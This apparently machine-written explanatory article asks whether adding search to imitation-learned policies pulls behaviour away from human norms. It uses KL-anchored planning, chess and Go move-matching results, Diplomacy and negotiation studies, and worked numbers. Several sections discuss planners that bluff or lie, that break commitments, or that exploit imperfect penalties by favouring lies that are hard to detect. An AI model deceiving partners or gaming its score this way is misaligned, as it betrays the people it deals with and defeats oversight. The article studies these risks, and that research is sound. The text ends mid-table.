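# Does search on top of an imitation-learned policy pull behaviour away from human norms?

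## Imitation, search and what counts as a human norm

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to a choice, or more often to a probability for each available choice. One way to get a policy is imitation, which means training a model on records of what people did so that it predicts what a person would do next. Search, also called lookahead, uses computation at the moment of decision to compare options by their predicted results. Many strong systems do both. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started with a network trained on human games and added search. Language models that first learned to predict human text now often draft several answers and keep the best one, or reason at length before replying.

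A model trained to imitate people picks up much of how they behave, including their manners and their usual reluctance to lie. Search then picks whatever scores best, and the score typically covers only winning, points or a rating. If people avoid an action for a reason the score leaves out, the score doesn't penalise that action, so search may choose it and pull behaviour away from human norms. Whether this happens depends on how the search procedure works and on what "human norm" means, since the phrase covers at least three different things.

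### Learning from human data

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as approximating an expert's policy from a dataset of the expert's behaviour. In the plainest case the dataset consists of pairs: a situation, and the action the expert took in it. The standard method for such data is behavioural cloning, which, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) put it in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, learns the policy that maximises the likelihood of the human data. Write τ(a|s) for the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. Training then minimises

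−Σ log τ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

over all the recorded pairs. If the model gave the person's actual move a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the total; at 0.05 it adds 3.0.

The sum doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. Any pattern that helps to predict people lowers the total, whether it is a skill or a superstition. This is how a policy picks up habits that nobody specified. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to write down but easy to demonstrate. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that a policy can also copy an imperfect expert's errors.

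*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a model trained on games from the website Lichess, with the players' clocks as well as the board as input. The model learned to play worse when short of time, without being given a rule to do so. In positions where the player had less than 5% of their time left, 11.4% of the model's moves were blunders, compared with 11.6% of the human players' moves. When the researchers kept the same positions but gave the model a comfortable clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. A twin model that never saw a clock blundered 9.5% of the time. A model can copy a habit only if its inputs include information about what triggers the habit; otherwise it learns an average over circumstances it cannot tell apart.

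Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a model on 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. The model wrote fluent English and was "overly willing to compromise". Some of that willingness may come from how replies are worded rather than from how people negotiate. There are fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counter-offer, so any single acceptance tends to get more probability than any single counter-offer, and a system that favours likely sentences will lean towards accepting.

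An imitation-learned policy strays from human behaviour even without search, because small errors lead it into situations that the human data never covered. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats this problem, known as covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. A fair test of search therefore compares a searching system with the bare imitator as well as with people. Cloning also records how people act but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that would explain the behaviour, but cloning does not, so a planner built on a clone has to get its score from somewhere else.

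### What search adds

Search needs four parts. The candidates are the options to compare. A forward model predicts what follows from each option, including how other people will respond. A value function is the model or rule that scores how good a position or outcome is for the agent. A choice rule turns the scores into an action, most simply by taking the option with the highest score. A single simulated continuation of the game or conversation is called a rollout.

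Human data can inform almost any of these parts of the search. The imitation-learned policy often supplies the candidates, and it can also serve as the forward model by simulating the other players. The value function can be trained on human games too, in which case it estimates how a game between people would go from the current position. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) contrasts two chess systems. Allie searches with policy and value models both trained on human play, while Matilda takes its candidate moves from a human model and its evaluations from a superhuman engine. "Search on top of imitation" thus covers systems in which only the choice rule departs from human data and systems in which the evaluations do as well.

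Five forms of search matter here.

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of possible continuations, one path at a time. In the version that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) use in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, each path follows, at every position s, the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · τ(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Q is the average result found so far, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts tries of the move, and c is a constant. Moves that the human model favours get an early bonus, which fades as the tries add up, and the agent ends by playing moves in proportion to how often it tried them.

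*One-turn equilibrium search* suits games in which everyone moves at once, such as Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) take each player's most likely sets of orders from an imitation-learned policy, usually five for every unit the player controls. They then let that policy play on for two or three rounds of movement and score the result with a value network. A procedure called regret matching replays the turn hundreds or thousands of times, shifting every player towards the orders that would have scored better. The agent then plays its own part of the resulting approximate equilibrium.

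*Dialogue rollouts* apply the idea to conversation. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation model generates 10 candidate messages and simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, producing both sides itself. It then sends the message with the highest average payoff.

*Best-of-n* leaves out the simulated future. A language model writes n complete answers, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the top one.

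*Long written reasoning* resembles search more loosely. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and may propose options, follow up their consequences and drop some of them. Training has taught the model to do something like search in words, so there is no separate value function or choice rule to inspect. That makes it hard to tell the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the training.

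Lewis and colleagues also explain why this might bear on honesty. People in their dialogues were generally honest, so the imitator gives deceptive messages a low probability, though they may earn a high reward. Imitation keeps such messages out because they are rare, but choosing messages only by reward ignores their rarity.

### Putting a price on leaving human behaviour

A planner can take account of both reward and rarity by paying a penalty for moving away from the human policy. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a planner's policy π and a human policy τ it is

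KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)),

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Take a negotiator with two options. People, and therefore τ, accept the offer on the table 90% of the time and make a counter-offer 10% of the time. A planner that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Always making the counter-offer costs log 10, about 2.30 nats, while always accepting costs only 0.11. The divergence is zero only when the two policies match exactly. It also depends on direction: for the half-and-half planner, KL(τ‖π) comes to 0.37 instead of 0.51. And if τ gives an option no probability at all, any use of that option makes KL(π‖τ) infinite.

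A human policy in this role is called the anchor policy. Jacob and colleagues built piKL, a family of planning algorithms, around the objective

maximise Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ),

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a and λ is the anchor strength, the weight on the penalty. For fixed values of Q the solution takes one line of calculus. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes, so Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be equal for every action. Solving for π gives

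π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Each human probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with reward. Bakhtin and colleagues' working version has an extra temperature term that shrinks as the calculation proceeds; when it reaches zero, their rule becomes this one.

Suppose that accepting the offer is worth 5 points and the counter-offer is worth 6. The anchor strength then decides how often the planner does what only one person in ten would do:

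| Anchor strength λ | Probability of the counter-offer |
|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 10% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% |
| 0.25 | 85.8% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

As λ goes to infinity, every factor exp(Q(a)/λ) goes to one and the planner becomes the imitator. As λ goes to zero, the best-scoring option takes all the probability, however rarely people choose it, provided that τ gave it some. If several options tie for best, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under τ.

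λ is measured in units of reward per nat, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving λ. The same value can therefore hold the policy close to the imitation-learned one in one game and let it move much further away in another.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search already has an anchor of this kind built in. Jacob and colleagues, drawing on Grill and colleagues, point out that this search approximately solves a similar problem, with the divergence taken in the other direction and the constant c setting the strength of the anchor. For a fixed amount of search, a very large c reproduces the human policy, while a c near zero gives a planner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward. A tree search that starts from a human-trained policy is therefore partly anchored to that policy, whether or not its designers intended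 this.

The penalty depends only on how rare an action is. If one person in ten would make a bold counter-offer and one in ten would tell a particular lie, both actions receive the same penalty. How well the penalty protects a norm depends on the kind of norm.

### Three things called "human norms"

In the weakest sense, behaviour is normal if it is what people usually do. This is *statistical likeness*, and chess researchers have the most developed ways to measure it. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) asked "What move will a human play?" instead of the usual question of which move one should play. Their measure, move-matching accuracy, is the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person made. The Maia-3 model, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reaches 57.1%, against a previous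 best of 55.9%. Accuracy near 100% is not a realistic expectation, since different people play different moves from the same position.

Accuracy counts only the model's top choice. If people make a mistake in some position one time in five, a model that never makes it loses hardly any accuracy while behaving quite unlike them. Log-likelihood is more sensitive because it uses the probability the model gave to the move actually played. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on steering chess models with written instructions, reports that probability directly as "expected accuracy". Dziwniel and Lu's two models, one with a clock and one without, differed by only 0.73 points in overall accuracy. In severe time trouble, though, the moves of the model without a clock were on average about 0.15 pawns better than the human level, while the other model stayed within 0.014 pawns of it.

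*Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention, which is still more or less the received view. On this account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem for a group and could have been otherwise. Some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as everyone does the same. People follow a convention because they expect others to. A review of Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms, *Norms in the Wild* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), makes clear that many regularities lack that feature. Blundering in time trouble is very common among chess players, but nobody relies on others to do it. Drivers at a four-way stop rely on each other's sense of whose turn it is, which is why Jacob and colleagues use that junction as an example of where a machine should follow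 human practice instead of its own solution.

Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the extreme case. In self-play, an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. Agents trained this way from scratch, in a cooperative game with free-form messages, would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They might understand one another perfectly and still be useless to an English speaker.

The natural way to measure how well an agent follows a convention is therefore to see how well it does with human partners, or with imitation-learned stand-ins where people are too slow or expensive. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 human participants, in which each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. With seven players, the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. Such a score mixes convention with skill, since a good tactician can do well while missing every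 signal that the other players send. Comparing the same agent's results among people with its results among copies of itself is more informative. Stand-ins can also fail to behave as people do. In Lewis and colleagues' negotiations, people often preferred no deal, which earned them nothing, to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partners failed to capture this.

The strongest sense covers *explicit norms*, the rules that people state and hold each other to, such as honesty, promise-keeping and fair sharing. Measures of this kind count breaches. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts broken commitments and lies in Diplomacy. A player breaks a commitment by saying they will make a move and then leaving it out of their final orders. A lie is a message that its sender marks as deceptive. The two overlap only partly, because a player may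 honestly change plans and forget to say so, or can mislead without stating anything false. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a language model's private plan, public announcement and final action to distinguish planned lies from changes of mind. A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simply counts actions that depart from the announcement, and finds them in about 56.6% of scenarios across nine leading models.

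Economists use the public goods game to study fair sharing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a version for language models in which each of seven players gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. If all seven share one pool, each token returns only about 0.23 of a token to the player who gave it, so a purely selfish player gives nothing, although the group does best if everyone gives everything. Players who give five tokens or fewer count as free riders. In the human experiment that this design follows, where players could join a group that punished and rewarded its members, people gave 18.3 tokens on average.

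An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta that combines a language model with a planner, behaved unusually but honestly. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which people played alongside Cicero, knowing that a bot was present. By the end, the players could identify it fairly reliably (an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 out of 1). They also suspected it of lying in 14.4% of its messages to them, twice the rate for messages from other people. Using a detector, the researchers found that Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so to one another in 1.5% of theirs. The players therefore seem to have suspected Cicero more because it was strange than because it broke commitments, though the size of the gap is uncertain because only about half of the cases the detector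 flags are genuine.

Some dishonest behaviour is typical of human Diplomacy players. For example, Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden, England supports the move, and the fleet attacks England in Norway instead, a manoeuvre any regular player will recognise. *PU-Lie* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive messages, reports that they make up about 4.5% of a much-used collection of 17,289 messages from 12 human games, or some 65 lies per game. Lies about planned moves are rarer, at under 1.7% of messages by the count in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). An imitator that learned perfectly from these games would lie at the same rate and to the same kinds of victim, and this would raise its score for human likeness.

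## Three answers and the points on which they part

People give three main answers to the question of whether search pulls an imitator away from human norms. Some expect search to make the imitator follow norms less, because the score it maximizes usually leaves them out. Others expect search to bring the imitator closer to people, because people think ahead and imitators copy that thinking badly. A third answer is that the effect could go either way, depending on the value function and the model of other people that the search uses.

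These answers conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters tend to have different kinds of behaviour in mind, though the same arithmetic applies to each. Those worried about honesty are thinking of actions that people avoid despite the benefit. Researchers who build chess models are more often thinking of actions that people avoid because, on reflection, they see no advantage in them.

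Take the game that Lewis and colleagues used, in which two negotiators divide a set of objects. The whole set is worth 10 points to each of them, though they value the individual objects differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The people in the dataset averaged 6.0 points. Now suppose that a negotiator has two messages to choose from. An honest offer is worth 6 points on average. A bluff, such as a false claim that only the book matters, is worth 7. People make the honest offer 95% of the time, so a model that imitates them perfectly gives it a probability of 0.95 and gives the bluff 0.05. Under the piKL rule, the planner's odds of bluffing are

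(0.05/0.95) · exp((7 − 6)/λ).

Only the gap between the two values matters, along with the anchor strength λ.

### Search wears norms away

The argument that search erodes human norms starts from how an imitator represents them. It gives bluffing a low probability but has no rule against it, and as Lewis and colleagues observed of deceptive messages, a rare act can still earn a high reward. The reward in their game is the value of the objects won, with no deduction for dishonesty. The bluff's low probability therefore counts against it, its extra point counts in its favour, and λ sets the relative weight of the two.

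At λ = 1 the planner bluffs 12.5% of the time, two and a half times as often as people do. The share rises to 28% at λ = 0.5, 74% at 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.1, although the bluff is worth one extra point at every λ.

If only one negotiator in a million would tell a particular lie, and the lie is again worth one extra point, the planner tells it half the time once λ falls to about 0.07. For the ordinary bluff, this happens at about 0.34. The lie is 50,000 times rarer among people than the bluff, but the planner tells it as often when the anchor is less than five times weaker.

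In planners with no explicit λ, more computation has a similar effect to a weaker anchor in piKL. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator, for instance, picks the best of 10 candidate messages. If 5% of the imitator's messages are bluffs and the simulations are accurate, the 10 candidates include at least one bluff 40% of the time, and the planner sends it. With 100 candidates, the figure is 99.4%.

The most general version of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns roughly as brains do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) observes that random actions almost never build a successful company or produce a new scientific theory, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He sees only two ways that work in practice, imitation and what he calls consequentialism,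 in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy aren't. Planning algorithms, however, exist to maximise an objective "by any means available", and Byrnes expects a very capable one to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps, unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

Byrnes objects to the obvious remedy, putting the norm into the score, because he sees planners as "ruthless-ifiers" that turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". This could happen in the negotiation example. Suppose the designers deduct 2 points for each bluff they catch. If they catch every bluff, bluffing earns 5 instead of 7 and the planner almost stops doing it. If they catch only one bluff in three, the average deduction is two thirds of a point, so bluffing is still worth 6.33 and a planner with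 λ = 0.1 bluffs about 60% of the time. If some bluffs are harder to detect than others, the planner will favour those because they have the best expected scores.

In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why he thinks imitators differ from planners built only to earn reward. In his example, someone with no social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream. They learn that queuing leads to ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but they join the queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people would also get a sense of whether queuing is what people are supposed to do, because they want to fit in. A language model trained to predict text doesn't need that wish, because training on records of what people do in a situation directly makes it more likely to do the same, whether or not it gains anything. A reward-seeking planner resembles the person without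 social instincts, for whom other people's norms are just facts about how the world works. Byrnes concludes that an agent with an incentive to follow norms in 95% of situations won't necessarily follow them in the 5% where doing so is against its interests.

This is mainly a forecast about future systems. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that current language models owe most of their abilities to imitation and less to reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with invented numbers. A model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, imitation supplies about 156 bits and reinforcement learning about 8. Byrnes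 thinks the dominance of imitation explains why the models mostly behave in recognisably human ways, and expects their niceness to become more dilute as developers train more for reward.

A commenter under the 2026 essay objects that some bits matter far more than others. A small change to a model's goals could affect safety a lot, while knowing which pastry a particular bakery is known for has no effect on it. The negotiation example supports this objection, since going from a 5% chance of bluffing to near certainty takes only about 4.3 bits. A small amount of optimisation could therefore remove a norm if all of it acted on that norm, even in a model that learned nearly everything it knows from human text.

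In the discussion under the "ruthless sociopath" essay, Byrnes and a commenter disagree about whether a system that keeps improving would retain what it learned from people. Byrnes imagines shutting millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. If they produced whole new sciences, some process inside the box must have selected which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only selection by results could do this for so long without going wrong, and that it would gradually override whatever the models had learned from people. The commenter replies that human beings built their sciences this way and still have social instincts, so a model that imitated how people invent things might keep those instincts too. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a familiar subject, but not the process by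 which Joe learns something entirely new. They disagree about how far imitation generalises, which a thought experiment can't settle.

Paul Christiano, whom Filan (2021) introduces as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, accepts a narrower version of the worry. In the discussion under his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says imitation is safer because the model won't deliberately do things that its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and Christiano thinks such a model will probably seek high ratings even in ways that are bad for the rater.

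Yet Christiano thinks it is "probably false" that imitation is safer when the models compared are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated and is unsure. An imitator has to be steered towards useful work, and one way is to have it predict which action would lead to a desired result. He considers this much less safe than having it predict what a demonstrator would do. Text from the web also contains scheming, since people with their own aims wrote all of it. His objection affects what any test of the erosion argument should compare. In the example, the bare imitator averages 6.05 points and a planner with λ = 0.1 gets almost 7. Someone who needs 7 points won't use the imitator alone, so the planner should be compared with other ways of getting 7 points, including prompts that elicit the imitator's most ruthless behaviour.

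### Search brings imitators closer to people

All of this assumes that the imitator reproduces human behaviour accurately. If it doesn't, a planner can move away from the imitator and closer to the people the imitator was supposed to copy.

The usual reason to expect search to make an imitator more human-like is that people plan. A chess player may spend several minutes working out what follows from a capture, while an imitation-learned network turns the position into move probabilities in a single pass. Jacob and colleagues argue that imitation therefore falls short in games that need complex planning, even when the training data comes from experts. They note that the strongest version of Maia, a family of chess imitators, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but seems to play clearly worse than an average 1950 player at most speeds. It does not show this weakness in bullet chess, where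 people have so little time that they rely mostly on intuition, as one would expect if the model lacked planning. However, the weakest Maia models seem to outperform the players they imitate when they stick closely to their most likely moves, because each player's peculiar mistakes get averaged away. Adding search to those models could make them less like their players in strength.

A numerical example with a blunder instead of a bluff shows the effect. One move is sound and worth 6. The other is a tempting capture that loses a piece three moves later and is worth 5. The imitator gives the capture a probability of 0.05 because it learned from hurried and careful players together and can't detect the refutation. Suppose careful players make the capture only 1% of the time.

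With λ = 1 the planner blunders 1.9% of the time, down from the imitator's 5% and closer to the careful players' 1%. At about λ = 0.6 it matches them. At lower values it becomes more careful than they are. It blunders 0.1% of the time at λ = 0.25, a tenth as often as they do, and almost never at λ = 0.1. The same search formula that multiplied the bluffs has cut the blunders to below even the careful players' rate.

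So the argument supports only limited search, anchored to the human policy. Jacob and colleagues make their claim for planners that are penalised for departing from that policy. They warn that search and self-play without this penalty may produce play that people find hard to understand and coordinate with. They also suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and are more sensitive to small differences in value. A smaller λ in the formula represents this greater sensitivity. The right amount of search would then depend on whom the model is supposed to resemble, and a setting that suits a master would be wrong for a beginner.

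Planning can also help an imitator recover when a mistake, such as knocking a cup sideways, puts it in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built a system that searches for a plan to recover. Its cloned policy proposes the next eight steps. The system generates many random adjustments to that plan and predicts the result of each with a world model, a network that has learned how actions change the robot's situation. It scores the results, generates new adjustments closer to those that scored well, and repeats. The robot then takes the first step of the corrected plan, and the process starts again.

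Jain and colleagues trained a reward model to tell situations in the expert demonstrations apart from those the robot got into, without anyone writing down what counts as success. The model gives high scores to situations that look "expert-like", and a planner uses these scores to search for ways to get back to where an expert would have been. Across a dozen manipulation tasks, the system did better than policies cloned from the same demonstrations, and it still did better when the cloned policies were given five to ten times as many. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, where the planner looks for corrective actions when the cloned driver begins to fail, and finds that the planner consistently recovers from situations that the cloned driver can't handle alone.

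These systems are also a partial reply to Byrnes. A planner that pushes hard on a fixed score will tend to exploit its flaws, but Jain and colleagues keep retraining the reward model on the planner's latest behaviour. If the robot earns a high score in a way no expert would, examples of that behaviour enter the training data and its score drops. The researchers report that the system is robust to such exploitation. To account for uncertainty in the planner's estimates, they also use five networks to predict how well a plan will turn out beyond the simulated steps, and lower the plan's score more when the predictions differ more.

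The reply has limits for social norms. The reward model's input is camera images and the robot's state, so it can penalise only departures from expert behaviour that show up there. A clumsy grip shows up, but a broken promise might leave the room looking the same as if the promise had been kept. Matching the states that experts reach is a good definition of success for stacking blocks, but many norms concern how someone reaches a state and what they say along the way.

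### Search has no direction of its own

As λ shrinks, the planner's average predicted score never falls, because the score's rate of increase with respect to 1/λ equals the variance of the scores under the planner's current policy, and a variance can't be negative. Honesty, convention and what people do enter the formula only through the starting probabilities. Bluffs became more common and blunders disappeared because the bluff scored above the alternative and the blunder below it.

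Search can make bluffing more or less common, depending on how other people respond. Suppose the honest offer always succeeds but partners walk away from a bluff two times in seven, leaving both sides with nothing. The average value of a bluff drops from 7 to 5. At λ = 1, the negotiator then bluffs 1.9% of the time, below the human rate of 5%, and more search makes bluffing even rarer.

A planner has to predict those responses before it can act on them. Suppose it simulates its partners with an imitator that predicts they will walk away only one time in twenty. The planner then values a bluff at 6.65, although bluffs earn 5.

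| Anchor strength λ | Bluff worth 7 | Bluff worth 5 | Bluff worth 5, but planner predicts 6.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| 0.25 | 74.2% | 0.1% | 41.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | under 0.001% | 97.2% |

With λ = 0.1, the mistaken planner bluffs 97.2% of the time and averages about 5.03 points, whereas the plain imitator would have bluffed less and averaged 5.95. Both differences come from the planner's inaccurate model of other people. Lewis and colleagues encountered this kind of error when their simulated partners gave in too readily.

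The planner's model of other agents matters even more for conventions. In Jacob and colleagues' example of a four-way stop, a planning car that predicts the other drivers correctly serves its own interests by following the local custom. A car that assumes every other driver is a copy of itself may settle on a different rule, which would cause accidents unless the other cars planned the same way.

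Search with exact value estimates would preserve norms that don't affect the score. The planner would choose between two equally good openings to a conversation in the same proportions as people do, however weak the anchor. But real planners estimate values from a limited number of simulations, and a weak anchor amplifies their errors, so strong search can change a harmless custom without improving the score. Suppose only 5% of people use an opening, and the planner overrates it by 0.05 points. At λ = 1 the error hardly affects how often the planner chooses that opening, but at λ = 0.01 the planner chooses it 89% of the time.

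Byrnes agrees with much of this. He describes planners as ruthless "unless the programmers go out of their way to make them non-ruthless", and he does not object to ruthless planners playing chess or designing computer chips. He also treats human beings as planners whose evolved social instincts make them care about other people. On that account, a decent person and a callous one may both be able to think ahead but want different things. The disagreement is over whether anyone can build a score that includes the right things. Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem. Jain and colleagues show that a score learned from demonstrations can work for moving objects around, but that is far from showing that one could capture honesty.

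Following a norm because it is advantageous also differs from following it regardless. The negotiator whose partners walk away from bluffs is honest 98% of the time at λ = 1, and an observer might well conclude that it had learned to value honesty. But if its partner has no choice but to accept, the bluff is worth 7 again. Byrnes's remark about the other 5% of situations applies here. People also respond to incentives, and some of the honesty in any human dataset is presumably prudence. But the imitator, which makes the honest offer 95% of the time in the first case, would keep doing so in the second if people did, while the planner changes with the incentive whatever people would do.

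"It depends on the score" is a weak prediction until it specifies what the score contains. It becomes useful when combined with the other two answers. If following a norm puts the agent at a disadvantage and the score omits the norm, search is likely to erode it. If people made their choice by thinking ahead and the imitator failed to match them, search should bring it closer to human behaviour. If others punish or reward the behaviour, the effect of search depends on how well the planner predicts their responses.

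### What would decide between them

The answers differ on six points. In chess and Go, the planning argument predicts that moderate search will match people's moves better than imitation alone and that heavy search will match them worse. If even light search made the match worse, the argument would lose its best case. The answers also differ on whether a planner that follows conventions well enough to succeed among copies of itself also does well among people, and whether a better model of people closes any gap. On honesty, the erosion argument predicts that negotiators who look ahead will mislead their partners more often than the imitators they started from, at least where partners can't tell or can't retaliate. Language models are a harder case because their training text contains saints, fraudsters and fictional villains, and picking the highest-scoring answer might produce behaviour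 like any of theirs. It is also unclear how much of a change in behaviour comes from search and how much from training on what search finds. Byrnes's argument covers both, and Jain and colleagues periodically train their cloned policy to copy the planner's corrections, so switching off the search would no longer restore the original imitator. Finally, everyone who relies on an anchor needs the penalty to keep working as planners get stronger. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) that it may not, because a model that merely predicts a trusted person leaves some probability on strange actions in unfamiliar situations, and a capable agent will exploit them.

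## Does lookahead make chess and Go moves less like people's?

A little lookahead makes the chess and Go moves of a model trained to imitate people slightly more like those of strong players, but too much makes the match worse. For weaker players, a little lookahead barely improves the match. Evidence is plentiful because chess sites record hundreds of millions of games, along with the players' ratings and clock times. Researchers can run the same model with and without search and compare how often each version picks the move the person played.

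Too much search can mean simulating too many continuations or giving too little weight to the moves that people would choose. In ordinary tree search, a single formula connects the two.

### How tree search holds on to the human model

At each position, Monte Carlo tree search tries the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · τ(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Each rollout follows such moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The value function scores that position, and Q(s,a) averages the scores for move a. The rest of the formula is a bonus, scaled by c, for moves that the human model favours. A move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it. While the search tries other moves instead, the bonus slowly grows, because √N(s) increases with every visit to the position.

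Suppose c is 2 and the search has visited a position 49 times, so √N(s) is 7. A move that people play 40% of the time, and that the search has tried 20 times, has a bonus of 2 × 0.4 × 7 / 21, or 0.27. An untried move that people play 2% of the time has a bonus of 0.28. If both moves have the same Q, the search is about to try the rare one. So when Q is equal across moves, visits are roughly proportional to how often people play each move, and only differences in Q change that.

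This bonus is what anchors tree search to the human model, and Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how strong the anchor is. Let π(a) be the share of visits that go to move a, counting one extra visit for each of the |A| legal moves to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus then equals λ · τ(a)/π(a), where

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N).

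The ratio τ(a)/π(a) is also the rate at which KL(τ‖π) falls as π(a) rises. Each rollout therefore goes to the move that, at the margin, does most to increase

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(τ‖π).

The share of visits approaches the policy that maximises this expression, π(a) = λ·τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the shares add up to one. As in piKL, a move's share is its human probability times a factor that grows with its value, but tree search reduces the share of bad moves less. If λ is 0.1 and a mistake lowers the value by a full point (a win counts 1 and a loss −1), tree search still gives the mistake roughly a tenth of its human share, while piKL gives it about one twenty-thousandth.

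Once the rollouts outnumber the legal moves, the anchor strength λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the search continues, so four times as many rollouts halve it. In Jacob and colleagues' main text, λ instead grows with √N, and the KL term has a plus sign. The plus sign must be a misprint, because with it a planner could raise its score without limit by cutting the probability of any move that people play toward zero. Their appendix keeps the plus sign but gives a weight that falls as c/√N. It leaves out |A|, the number of legal moves, because a Go position can have 362 of them and they ran only 50 rollouts, so the extra visits would have far outnumbered the real ones.

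Suppose people play one move 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the less popular move is worth 0.1 more, or five percentage points of winning chances. With 49 visits and the appendix's version of the weight, λ is c/7.

| Exploration constant c | Anchor strength λ | Share of visits to the less popular, better move |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no search) | Infinite | 30% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 31.5% |
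| 2 | 0.29 | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 62.7% |

A program that plays its most-visited move switches to the better move as c falls from 1 to 0.5. Keeping c at 2 and running 16 times as many rollouts has the same effect as cutting c to 0.5.

### The early result and its reversal

In the first careful test, search made models worse at predicting human chess moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia by taking the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and training it on human games instead. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, and tested them on about 500,000 positions per band. Adding 10 rollouts of tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference, so they left search out of Maia.

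They also found that an ordinary engine doesn't play more like people when it searches less, though many chess sites assume it does when they offer weakened computer opponents. Stockfish, a superhuman engine, matched people's moves only 33% to 41% of the time across 15 depth limits. The strongest versions predicted people's moves best at almost every rating, including those of much weaker players. A shallow search makes an engine easier to beat, but doesn't give it the habits that a policy learns from human games.

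Jacob and colleagues then got the opposite result on search using Maia's own networks. Each network also has a value function trained on human games, so both the candidate moves and their evaluations came from human play. They ran 50 rollouts per move and varied c. For Go, they trained a similar network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. The figures below are move-matching accuracy, and the number in each Maia model's name is the rating of the players it imitates.

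| Model | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
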